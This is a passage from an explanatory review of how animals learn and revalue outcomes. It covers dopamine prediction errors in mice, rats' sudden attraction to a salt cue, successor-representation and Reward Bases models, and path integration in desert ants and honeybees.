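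Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain where the sensor was, and whether the turn was rewarded made little difference. Greenstreet and colleagues identify this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted in the situation. In a simple version, the action taken counts as 1, so if a mouse turns left at a sound that has predicted a left turn with a strength of 0.2, the error is 0.8. Once that strength reaches 0.9, the error is 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the turn, even if the turn was a mistake.

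The recordings fit this description. The response in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task (nine mice, P = 0.006), and changes in how they moved explained little of the drop. The response grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mice made a practised turn after a new sound (six mice, P = 0.01). Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it.

Greenstreet and colleagues also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice came to favour the opposite side (P = 0.018 in ten mice with weaker light, P < 0.001 in seven with stronger light). The stimulation didn't shift their choice on the same trial, and in a separate test they neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it. This is good evidence that the dopamine strengthened a habit of responding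 without acting as a reward.

A system like this can't discover what is worth doing. In a computer model, an agent with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because its first choices were random and it learned to repeat them in equal proportion. An agent with both action and reward prediction errors learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. Reward first produced a preference for the correct turn, and repetition then strengthened that preference.

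Real mice seem to learn in the same two stages. Inactivating cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once mice chose correctly on more than about 65 per cent of trials. Eleven mice without a working striatal tail learned more slowly than ten controls (P = 0.0006) and reached a lower peak performance (P = 0.002). Removing only the region's dopamine supply, in nine mice, had similar effects.

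The tail therefore seems to store a learned policy with no value attached, whereas the jewel beetle's courtship may follow an innate one. An animal following the learned policy might keep repeating an action after the outcome had lost its value, as happens with habits. *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), a statement from the researchers' institute, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, says the team was still testing whether habits need this signal.

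"Value-free" describes the action prediction error signal better than it describes the tail of the striatum, because dopamine there also helps animals learn about threats. In *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit*, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in the tail follows prediction errors while male mice learn which cues signal danger. Inhibiting the dopamine fibres there impaired this learning, and exciting them enhanced it. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threats in the same mice that showed action prediction errors, and suggest that two genetically different groups of dopamine neurons may supply the region.

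### Reward errors that depend on beliefs

Some apparent exceptions to the reward prediction error theory may come from wrong assumptions about what state the animal thinks it is in, because the formula compares the values of two states. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, using an experiment that had seemed to contradict the theory.

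Mice learned that water followed one odour 75 per cent of the time. Some then also got water at other times without warning, while others got the same extra water, always after a different odour. In both groups, water still followed the first odour 75 per cent of the time. But the mice that got water without warning licked less in anticipation when they smelled the first odour (11 mice, P < 0.001), and their dopamine response to it fell (eight mice, P < 0.001). Extra water that came after the second odour didn't reduce the licking, and it reduced the dopamine response less (five mice).

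The formula explains this if waiting can have value. In the monkey example, waiting had a value of 0, so the error at the light after training was 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If free juice raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, although the light is as good a sign of juice as before. If another cue announces the extra juice, that juice is always further off while the animal waits, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower.

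The best model also included the mouse's uncertainty about time. It divided the wait into an early part and a late part, which the mouse can't observe directly. If b is the mouse's belief that it is in the late part, expressed as a probability, the value of waiting is

V = b × V(late) + (1 − b) × V(early)

As time passes, b rises, and so does V. This matched the licking of mice that got unannounced water. After an odour that meant no water, they stopped licking, then gradually resumed as the next trial approached.

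Qian and colleagues also tested a rival theory that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues before it. They tried about 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference between announced and unannounced water. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the results reaffirm the reward prediction error theory against recent challenges.

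They do so against this rival, but they don't explain Costa's neutral sounds. Water was available in training and in both conditions that Qian and colleagues compared, so their task could not show what dopamine does without a reward. Their explanation also requires prediction, because the states in their model depend, as they acknowledge, on "the world model of the learnt transition structure". A dopamine response can therefore be an error purely about reward and still change when the animal's beliefs about events change.

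Their simulations suggest an influence in the other direction too. They trained artificial neural networks of up to 50 units to predict reward, using only the reward prediction error to correct them. Activity in the larger networks came to resemble the beliefs in the hand-built model. A network can thus learn something about how events unfold from errors about reward, as long as that knowledge helps to predict reward. A rat would not learn from such errors that sound B follows sound A if neither sound had yet been linked to food.

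The wider dispute about dopamine is still open. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports an experiment that replaced natural rewards with stimulation of dopamine fibres in mice. The results supported the standard theory. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports a backward-looking theory. It found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, so the number of cue-reward pairings in a fixed period doesn't affect how much they learn.

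In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from each trial, while other signals determine the direction in which its behaviour changes. What dopamine signals may also vary across the brain. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine at four sites reflected both the intensity of a stimulus and how reward compared with expectations, and that expectations counted for more in the striatum than in the amygdala or prefrontal cortex.

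### One teaching signal and separate memories

The evidence from neutral sounds is strong enough to conclude that dopamine helps animals learn facts as well as values. Costa and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the same small regions. Their sensors add up the dopamine from many nerve fibres, so different fibres could carry different errors. But they also cite recordings in which single dopamine neurons responded both to the amount of a reward and to sensory features that did not affect its value. Damage to such neurons would probably impair both kinds of learning. Evaluation and prediction are therefore not anatomically separate in this dopamine signal, at least in rodents.

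The values and facts that the dopamine signal teaches can still be separate. The rats learned that sound B follows sound A when B was worth nothing. B then gained value, and the next time the rats heard A, they looked for food. The simplest explanation is that they had stored the order of the sounds separately from B's value, so a change in that value could immediately change their response to A.

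The orbitofrontal result counts against another explanation, that B reminded the rats of A while they were eating and A gained a stored value of its own. Silencing spared the response to B, which had a stored value from direct training, so it should also have spared the response to A if A had one.

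## Changing what an outcome is worth without relearning what leads to it

Costa's rats changed their response to one sound after the sound that followed it had gained value. Whether an animal can adjust this way depends on how it stores what it has learned.

### One maze stored in three ways

Suppose a maze has two doors. The left door opens into a hall that leads to a room with cheese, and the right door into a hall that leads to a room with water. For a rat that is hungry and slightly thirsty, the cheese is worth 10 and the water 4. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a reward on the next step counts in full, the left door has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right door 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

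The rat could store only a value for each place. It would then have the numbers 9 and 3.6 for the doors, but no record that the 9 came from cheese.

Alternatively, the animal could store a map of which place leads to which, and a separate list of what each place is worth. To choose a door, it would follow the map from each door to the end and look up what that place is worth. This is flexible, but the amount of calculation grows quickly in a maze with many branches.

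The successor representation is a compromise. For each place, the rat stores how often it can expect to visit every other place later on, and it multiplies these expected visits by what the places are worth:

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s,s′) R(s′)

M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ for an animal that starts in s and follows its usual policy, with later visits counted for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that simple learning rules like those that produce stored values can also use such a representation. In the maze, M from the left door to the cheese room is 0.9, so the left door's value is again 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rat chooses a door using only this total, without looking up where the hall leads.

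All three methods send the rat left. To tell them apart, an experimenter could change a reward by feeding the rat cheese in its home cage until cheese is worth nothing to it. Another day, when the rat is hungry again, the experimenter could change a path by swapping the far ends of the halls, so that the left hall leads to the water and the right to the cheese. The rat learns this from a few runs that start in the halls, and then chooses between the doors.

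| What the rat stores | Values at first (left, right) | After it has eaten its fill of cheese | After the halls swap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for each place | 9, 3.6 | 9, 3.6 | 9, 3.6 |
| A map and separate worths | 9, 3.6 | 0, 3.6 | 3.6, 9 |
| Expected visits and separate worths | 9, 3.6 | 0, 3.6 | 9, 3.6 |

The right-hand door is the better choice after either change. A rat with a map chooses it both times, but a rat with only stored values never does. A rat with a successor representation adjusts immediately when the worth of cheese changes. When the route changes, however, the visits it expects from each door still reflect the old route until it has started some runs at the doors.

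Even when only the reward changes, the animal may not fully adjust. How often it expects to visit each state depends on its policy, as in the latent-learning model of Menezes and colleagues. If the new reward makes a different route best, expected visits learned under the old policy may lead it to choose the wrong route.

### A sudden need for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed what an outcome was worth by giving rats a bodily need they had never had before. A metal lever came out of the wall, along with a sound, just before each squirt of salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not normally drink it. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came out before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings,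 the 12 rats approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state that laboratory rats on an ordinary diet hardly ever experience. The next day, they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it (P = 0.038) and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (P = 0.008). They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although such strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

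General excitement cannot explain this, because the rats' behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive. In a later test, after the rats' sodium had recovered, their attraction to the salt lever fell sharply. This drop is weaker evidence than the first test, because by then the rats had tasted the strong solution while they needed salt, and had drunk a milder one as they recovered.

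An earlier experiment from the same laboratory used tones, which a rat cannot approach or nibble. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) report in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, at first fired strongly only to the tone for sugar. Once the rats were in the new state of needing sodium, these cells fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt, before the rats had tasted salt again.

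A single stored value couldn't have produced this change, because every past experience of the salt lever had been bad. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have stored which taste the lever predicted separately from how bad that taste had been. When their bodies needed sodium, saltiness became attractive, and the old link from lever to saltiness made the lever attractive too. In the identity at the start of this report, R changed and P stayed the same, which is about as direct a demonstration as behaviour can provide that the two can be computed separately.

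The rats had no chance to learn salt's new worth, so their brains must be built to make saltiness good when they need sodium. Dayan and Berridge also cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their learned responses when they came to need salt. This kind of revaluation therefore does not require the orbitofrontal cortex, which seemed necessary for the inference about neutral sounds.

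### Models that need less than a map

Zhang and colleagues explain the salt result by leaving the learned values alone and adjusting them when the animal meets the cue again. Let r be the learned reward that the cue predicts and V(s′) the learned value of whatever comes later. A bodily factor κ (kappa) then acts on r in one of two ways:

Ṽ = κr + γV(s′) or Ṽ = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Ṽ is the cue's motivational value at that moment. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and both formulas give the learned value. Suppose r for the salt lever is −1.3, nothing of value follows the salt, and sodium need raises κ to 5. Multiplying r by κ gives −6.5, which makes the lever even more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ to r instead gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, which makes the lever mildly attractive.

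Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when an outcome becomes more or less attractive, and addition when it changes from bad to good or the reverse. Multiplying by a negative number would also turn bad into good, but it would reverse the ranking of the outcomes, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the most attractive.

The formulas describe the change but don't explain how a brain produces it. Dayan and Berridge point out that to apply the right κ, an animal must have stored which outcome the cue predicts and must separate the next reward from later ones. They consider this a kind of world model already, though it could be as small as a link from a lever to a taste.

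Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a method that does not store even that link. The animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water or salt, and combines them when it chooses:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) is the discounted amount of reward type i that usually follows state x, and mᵢ is the animal's current need for that reward. The animal learns each Vᵢ from a separate prediction error, just as it learns an ordinary stored value. Suppose that for the salt lever, V is 1 for salt and 0 for everything else. If m for salt is −1 in a rat with plenty of sodium, the lever's value is −1. If the rat becomes short of sodium and m rises to 1, the lever's value also rises to 1 without any new learning.

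In the maze, this rat would store 0.9 units of food for the left door and 0.9 units of water for the right, and give food a weight of 10 and water a weight of 4. After a large meal, the weight for food would fall to 0 and the rat would go right. After the halls swapped ends, it would make the same mistake as a rat with a successor representation.

Millidge and colleagues describe Reward Bases as a compressed successor representation that keeps only what matters for reward. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of object, the two methods performed about equally well, but the successor representation stored 1,296 numbers and Reward Bases stored 108. However, Reward Bases lets an animal adjust only to changes in the value of reward types it already tracks. If cheese and grain both counted as food, for instance, one weight would cover both, and the rat couldn't value cheese less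 without also valuing grain less.

Reward Bases matters for separability because it keeps evaluation and prediction separate without a world model. Each Vᵢ is a forecast of how much of something will come, and only the weights make that amount good or bad. But the forecasts are of little use except for obtaining rewards, and they do not include the steps that lead to those rewards.

Some evidence suggests that brains use such a method. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it, which is more neurons than expected by chance (P < 0.001). Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, so the brain does not seem to have a separate set of dopamine neurons for each. The data come from one animal,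 and Millidge and colleagues call this test preliminary. They also cite an experiment in which rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. The rats then released less dopamine the first time the lever for that reward appeared, which would not be expected if the brain were using an ordinary stored value.

In its simplest form, the model learns equally well about every reward, whether or not the animal needs it, but real animals do not seem to. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment that trained rats with a cue for salt, some while they were short of sodium and others while their sodium was normal. The researchers later tested both groups while they were short of sodium. Dopamine rose at the cue in the rats that had been short of sodium during training, but only at the salt itself in the others, as if they had never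 learned what the cue meant.

Van Swieten and Bogacz explain this with a learning rule that multiplies by need twice. The prediction error is m(r − V), where m is the need, r the amount received and V the amount expected. V then changes in proportion to m times that error, or m²(r − V). In their simulations, m was 0.2 for rats close to balance and 2 for rats short of sodium, so the rats close to balance learned at a hundredth of the speed of the sodium-deprived rats.

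This is hard to reconcile with the salt lever experiment, because Robinson and Berridge's rats learned what the lever predicted while they had plenty of sodium. Perhaps the salt solution was so disgusting that the rats had good reason to learn what came before it. Either way, an animal's needs during training can influence which predictions it learns, even if it can later combine those predictions with a new need.

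### Lever pressing and the need to taste

The salt lever was only a signal, and nothing the rats did to it had ever affected the salt. The results differ when the animal has to act to get the outcome.

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then paired the pellets with illness to lower the pellets' value. After short training, rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less, but after long training the dislike did not reduce their pressing. In one of Adams's experiments, illness reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in rats that had earned 500.

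The usual explanation is that long practice creates a habit, a response to the lever that no longer depends on any record of the pellets. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, which they call defocusing. With long training, the rat's prediction may become vaguer, so that it expects something tasty but not specifically a sugar pellet. Disgust at sugar pellets would then not affect its pressing, even though it was still acting on a prediction. Defocusing would be hard to distinguish from a habit in an ordinary devaluation test.

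Even at the same stage of training, rats can adjust one response to a food's new worth but not another. In an experiment by Peter Holland, which Dayan and Berridge describe, rats were trained extensively with a food and then came to dislike it. When they met a cue for the food, they put their heads into the food dish less often, but the cue still made them press harder on the lever that had produced the food.

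In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine changed rats' hunger instead of making them dislike the food. He trained some rats to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry. When he later tested them hungry, without giving any food, they pressed no more than before unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Rats trained hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food while full. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. A rat has to eat a food while hungry to learn how good it is in that state, and its pressing depends on what it remembers of eating the food.

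An older maze experiment by Donald Thistlethwaite, also described by Dayan and Berridge, gave a similar result. Rats that had always been thirsty in the maze kept going to the water when they were hungry instead of thirsty, and ignored a place with food. They switched to the food after eating there while hungry.

These rats do seem to store their predictions of an outcome separately from its worth, at least after short training. But they remember that worth from past experience, and a new drive cannot change it directly. The salt lever, by contrast, became attractive to rats that had not yet had any good experience of salt.

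Some experiments found this difference with salt itself. According to Robinson and Berridge, rats newly in need of sodium have failed to repeat actions that used to produce salt until they tasted it again. Other rats did press more on a lever they associated with salt, but that lever was also a distinctive cue for salt, so its attractiveness may have been enough to make them press.

Researchers disagree about why actions and cues differ. Dickinson and Balleine argue that planned actions always use remembered worths. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planning system can work out the new worth, but its estimate is uncertain, so habit controls the action until the animal tastes the outcome. Dayan and Berridge add that there may be less uncertainty with a cue, because the animal does not also have to estimate whether its action will work.

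Drug studies provide some evidence that the mechanisms are different. Dayan and Berridge report that rats can learn a food's new worth by tasting it even when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. The same kind of drug does weaken the pull of a cue. These findings do not rule out Daw's suggestion, because a single store of knowledge could influence behaviour by two routes, only one of which needs dopamine.

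### Wanting, liking and learning

Evaluation may have separable parts. Berridge distinguishes three processes that usually occur together. "Liking" is the pleasure of a reward when it occurs. Researchers measure it in rats by movements such as licking the lips or paws, which rats make after sweet tastes, whereas they gape after bitter ones. "Wanting", or incentive salience, draws an animal toward a reward or a cue for it. Learning provides the predictions that connect the cue to the reward. Berridge puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. He also distinguishes "wanting" from the ordinary desire of a person who expects to enjoy something.

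In the salt experiment, "wanting" and "liking" changed together, without new learning. When sodium need made the lever attractive, more than 80 per cent of the rats also made some of the movements associated with pleasant tastes while they waited for salt, although none was delivered.

Evidence from dopamine better separates motivation from learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier work and tested rats that had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that animals don't need dopamine to enjoy a reward or to learn to expect it, but that dopamine influences how strongly they are drawn to it. Their conclusion about learning is too broad, because in later experiments stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about cues. But animals may be able to learn some things about reward without dopamine, even if it normally contributes.

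Zhang and colleagues tried to separate prediction, "wanting" and "liking" in one experiment. Rats learned that a first cue came before a second cue, which came before sugar. The first cue was the most informative, because it predicted everything that followed. Rats searched for sugar most during the second cue, just before the sugar arrived. Pleasure should be greatest at the sugar itself. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, should therefore have most effect on the response to the first cue if it acts on prediction, to the second cue if it acts on "wanting", and to the sugar if it acts on "liking".

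Their first formula predicts that raising κ increases the value of the second cue but not the first. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue's value is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 whatever κ is, because no reward comes directly after it. The second cue's value is κ × 1, which doubles if amphetamine raises κ from 1 to 2. Recordings from the ventral pallidum matched this prediction. Amphetamine made cells there respond more to the second cue, as did a course of high doses that had ended a month earlier, and the two effects were additive.

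The experiment shows that a drug can strengthen the response to a cue without strengthening all responses connected with the reward. It is less certain that the three responses correspond to prediction, "wanting" and "liking", because that interpretation depends on the theory the experiment was meant to test. The second cue also differs from the first in its timing.

Berridge also describes a study in which people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. People addicted to cocaine have also worked for doses too small to produce any effect they could feel. Berridge thinks addiction involves a lasting increase in "wanting", so a person can crave a drug without expecting to enjoy it. If he is right, strong motivation can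 conflict with accurate predictions as well as make up for poor ones.

Experiments on salt complicate the link between dopamine and "wanting". Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from dopamine neurons in six rats. A taste of salt reduced the neurons' activity below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium, but increased it when they were short of sodium, and by more than sugar did.

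In other rats, Verharen and colleagues silenced the nucleus accumbens. These rats started licking the salt less often, but each bout of licking lasted about as long as before. The researchers took this to mean that the rats were less motivated to get salt but appreciated it as much, which fits Berridge's distinction. Yet a drug that blocked dopamine receptors in the same region did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt. The dopamine neurons respond to the new worth of salt, but rats do not seem to need dopamine in the nucleus accumbens to act on that new worth.

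### Changing the path in experiments with people

The animal experiments mostly changed rewards. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on changes in both rewards and paths, using a task much like the maze with two halls. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes the task in detail. Participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw new sequences that started from the second picture. In one condition the researchers had swapped only the rewards, and in the other they had swapped the third pictures along with their rewards. Finally, participants chose between the two first pictures, which they had not seen since the change.

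People would fail in both conditions if they relied only on stored values, and succeed in both if they relied only on a map. Participants did much better than chance in both but made a fair number of mistakes. They did slightly better when the rewards had changed than when the sequence had. A mixture of stored values and a map does not easily explain this difference, because stored values fail equally in both conditions. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine a map with a successor representation, which helps only when rewards change.

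Other methods could produce the same pattern. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced it with a program that stored simulated memories of individual events and searched them for situations similar to the present one. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulated a learner that has a map but updates rewards faster (a learning rate of 0.9) than paths (0.3). Such a learner would also adjust better to a changed reward than to a changed path. The difference between the conditions is therefore only weak evidence that people use a successor representation. It is better evidence that people find it somewhat easier to revise what an outcome is worth than what leads to it. Under any of these explanations, people store the two at least partly separately.

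Whether an animal can revalue an outcome without relearning what leads to it seems to depend more on the response and the training than on the species. A rat can reverse its reaction to a cue for salt at once, but it has to eat a food while hungry before hunger changes how hard it works for that food. A rat that has pressed a lever for food for long enough may keep pressing even after the food has come to disgust it. In each case the rat may have the same knowledge of what leads to what, but only some of its behaviour uses that knowledge when the outcome's value changes.

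## How ants and bees navigate with little knowledge of the terrain

A foraging ant leaves the nest to look for food, and once it has food, it wants to return to the nest. Like the rats that suddenly needed salt, it can act on its new goal at once, and it needs very little information about the ground it crosses.

### Path integration

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. It may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest before it finds food, and then it runs almost straight back to a small hole in the ground. It does this by keeping a running estimate of its position from its own movements, a method called path integration. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ant gets its direction from light patterns in the sky, the earth's magnetic field and the wind, and it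 measures distance by its strides and by how fast the ground seems to move past its eyes.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east, then 40 metres north, and finds food there. If the first number in each pair is metres east and the second is metres north, its position X is the sum of the two legs:

X = (30, 0) + (0, 40) = (30, 40)

The home vector is the same pair with the signs reversed, (−30, −40). The nest is therefore 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away in a straight line. On a winding path the ant adds up many short legs in the same way, and it can forget each leg after adding it. If it has to walk 10 metres west around an obstacle on the way home, X becomes (20, 40) and the home vector becomes (−20, −40).

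Small errors in each measurement add up over a long trip, and ants behave as if they allow for this. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that they search for the nest over a wider area after longer trips. Ants keep the vector in long-term memory after they get home, and can reverse its signs again to return to the same food several days later.

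### Running away from the nest

Path integration tracks only the ant's own movements, so the estimate doesn't change when someone picks the ant up and carries it. This is why desert ants ran away from their nest entrance in an earlier experiment by two members of Voegeli and colleagues' team. The experimenters caught 15 ants at a feeder eight metres south of the nest and released them less than two centimetres from the entrance. The nest's smell and the small landmarks around it were present, and other ants were hurrying in and out. One ant even stumbled into the hole but came straight out again. All 15 ran about eight metres north before they began to search.

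The experimenters caught 20 other ants at the feeder and made them go into the nest. Seventeen came out within six hours, and all of them headed towards the feeder. Being inside the nest had evidently reset their position to zero, so their stored food vector pointed the right way again. More ants headed towards the feeder when tested on a small round platform, even after the experimenters had turned it by 180 degrees so that any smell or mark on it would lead the wrong way.

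Nobody knows exactly what causes the reset. Another 20 ants spent five minutes in small dark cages in the nest entrance, where they could touch its walls and their nestmates. When the experimenters opened the cages, 16 of them still ran away from the nest.

The ants do recognise the surroundings of their nest. In a related experiment, ants in unfamiliar terrain ran the full length of their home vector, and the experimenters then set up four black cylinders like those around the ants' nest. The ants went to the cylinders and searched there. When the experimenters took the cylinders away, the ants returned to where they had estimated the nest to be by path integration, so the landmarks had attracted them without correcting that estimate.

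The ant running away from its nest is still trying to get home, but its estimate of its own position is wrong by eight metres. Someone who saw only this run might think the ant no longer wanted to go home.

Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002) tested whether ants could learn to correct for being moved in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*. Whenever an ant reached the feeder, the researchers carried it to another place nearby and let it find its own way home. The ant first followed its usual home vector and then searched for the nest. Even after more than 50 such trips in a row, the ants never took the direct route home.

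The ants did adjust their home vector a little, but the vector they followed back to the food turned by the same angle. Wehner and colleagues conclude that ants cannot learn one vector for the way out and a different one for the way back. Suppose the feeder is 10 metres north of the nest and the release point is 5 metres east of the feeder. The ant would need to store (0, 10) for the way out and (−5, −10) for the way home. If it has a single vector and only reverses the signs for the trip home, any change that improves one trip makes the other worse.

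This is better evidence of a weak world model than the ants' behaviour at the nest entrance, because these ants had dozens of chances to learn.

### Changing the goal by changing the active memory

The biorobotics researcher Barbara Webb has proposed a minimal model that may account for most insect navigation. It combines path integration with two kinds of memory. A vector memory is a copy of the path integrator's state at a place where the insect found something worth returning to. A view memory is an image the insect stored while facing or moving towards a goal.

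When a vector memory is active, the insect walks in the direction given by

G − X

where G is the stored position of the goal and X is the insect's present position. For the nest, G is (0, 0). Let the food at (30, 40) in the earlier example be feeder A, and suppose the ant also knows a feeder B at (−20, 40).

| Active goal | Course from the nest | Course from feeder A |
|---|---|---|
| Nest (0, 0) | None, already there | 30 m west and 40 m south |
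| Feeder A (30, 40) | 30 m east and 40 m north | None, already there |
| Feeder B (−20, 40) | 20 m west and 40 m north | 50 m west |

The same subtraction gives every course in the table. To change its goal, the ant only has to change which vector is active. Its compass, its estimate of its own position and the other stored vectors stay the same.

An insect uses a view memory by turning until what it sees best matches a stored image. It then faces roughly the way it did when it stored the image, and it doesn't need to know where it is or which image it has matched. *Varieties of visual navigation in insects* (Freas and Spetch, 2022) describes insect navigation in general as a set of feedback systems that reduce the difference between the cues at the animal's present location and those at its goal. Hershberger explained a chick's approach to food in much the same way, and such systems fail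 in similar ways. Migrating monarch butterflies, for instance, cannot correct their heading after an experimenter moves them far off their route.

Webb's model also lacks most of what people expect from a map. It does not store the order of the views, where each was seen, or where feeder B is relative to feeder A.

An insect's motivational state determines which of its memories are active. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) simulates this with a small network of motivation units that compete in three pairs: forage or stay in the nest, travel out or home, and go to feeder A or feeder B. Finding food switches the simulated ant from the outward state to the homeward one. Each landmark memory is tied to a feeder and a direction of travel, and it affects steering only if the units for both are active. In one run, a landmark that the ant had learned on the way out had no effect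 when the ant crossed it on the way home.

Real ants also learn separate views for the outward and homeward trips. When Wehner's group took ants that were nearly home with food and put them down on their familiar outward route, the ants searched as if they were lost. They couldn't use what they had learned on that route to get home. A view memory of this kind hardly counts as part of a world model, because it serves only one purpose. The stored vectors are more versatile, since the vector for a feeder can guide the ant there from any position its path integrator has tracked.

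This arrangement is a simple form of computational separability in which motivation selects G, path integration supplies X, and either can change without the other. The separation is incomplete because what the ant values also affects what it remembers. It stores a vector for a place where it found food, but probably not for places where it found nothing.

### A shortcut without a map

According to the table, an ant that finds feeder A empty can go straight to feeder B by a route it has never walked. Voegeli and colleagues tested this with two metal channels that led from a nest at an angle of 45 degrees. The walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. Feeder A was 4.5 metres along one channel, and feeder B was 5.7 metres along the other. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and two more to A.

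The researchers then removed the feeders and opened a new channel at A, which led towards B on one side and away from it on the other. An ant searching in a channel runs back and forth. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. If ants picked a side at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 70 experiments. Of 17 ants that had visited only feeder A, eight made their first turn on the left and nine on the right.

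The ants' errors provide further evidence. An ant that can see only a strip of sky misjudges directions by an amount that depends on the time of day. A and B were 4.1 metres apart, but the researchers calculated from earlier work that the distance would seem to the ants to be between about 2.3 and 5.7 metres. Ants expected to underestimate the distance searched mostly short of B, and ants expected to overestimate it searched beyond B. A smell or mark left at B would not explain this pattern.

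These ants could take the new shortcut from A to B without knowing how B lies in relation to A. The shortcut is therefore not proof of a cognitive map, a single representation of how places lie in relation to one another, although researchers since Tolman have often treated it as the mark of one. An ant at A has a position estimate of (30, 40) because it has just walked there. When it fails to find food, the memory of A weakens and the memory of B takes over. G − X then gives 50 metres west. Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant took the same kind of shortcut, although their network cannot subtract one stored vector from another.

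*Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* had already shown that ants use this comparison to approach food they have visited before. When a tunnel led ants off course, they ran straight from its far end to the feeder.

Someone could draw a map from a set of positions measured from the same nest. A person with that map could recognise a place and work out from there where other places are, but an ant that cannot recognise its position at its own nest entrance shows no sign of this ability. Voegeli and colleagues hesitate even to use the term "vector map", because they have no evidence that ants link stored vectors to any familiar place except the nest.

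### The case for a map in honeybees

A flying bee sees the layout of roads, fields and rivers from above, while an ant mostly sees what rises around it. Menzel (2023) argues in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* that, because of this difference, results from ants do not carry over to bees and minimal models like Webb's are not sufficient to explain how bees navigate.

Menzel's best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which he and his colleagues caught bees that knew a feeder and the area around their hive, released them elsewhere in that area, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the direction and distance they had been about to fly when caught, which led them to the wrong place, and then searched in loops. Each bee eventually stopped searching and flew fast and straight. About two thirds flew directly to the hive. The rest flew to the feeder first and then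 home along the usual route, although few of them landed at the feeder. The bees seemed to know where they were and to be able to choose between destinations.

Cruse and Wehner use landmarks to explain the direct flights home. A searching bee comes across a landmark that it associates with a homeward direction, and flies that way. The flights to the feeder are harder for them to explain. Suppose the feeder is 300 metres east of the hive, and the experimenter carries a bee from the feeder to a point 300 metres north of it. The bee flies 300 metres west, as it would have done to get home from the feeder, and ends up 300 metres north of the hive. A familiar landmark there may direct it south, towards home. If its memory of the feeder also becomes active, its path integrator directs it 300 metres east. A bee that alternates between the two directions will fly south-east, which happens to be the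 way to the feeder.

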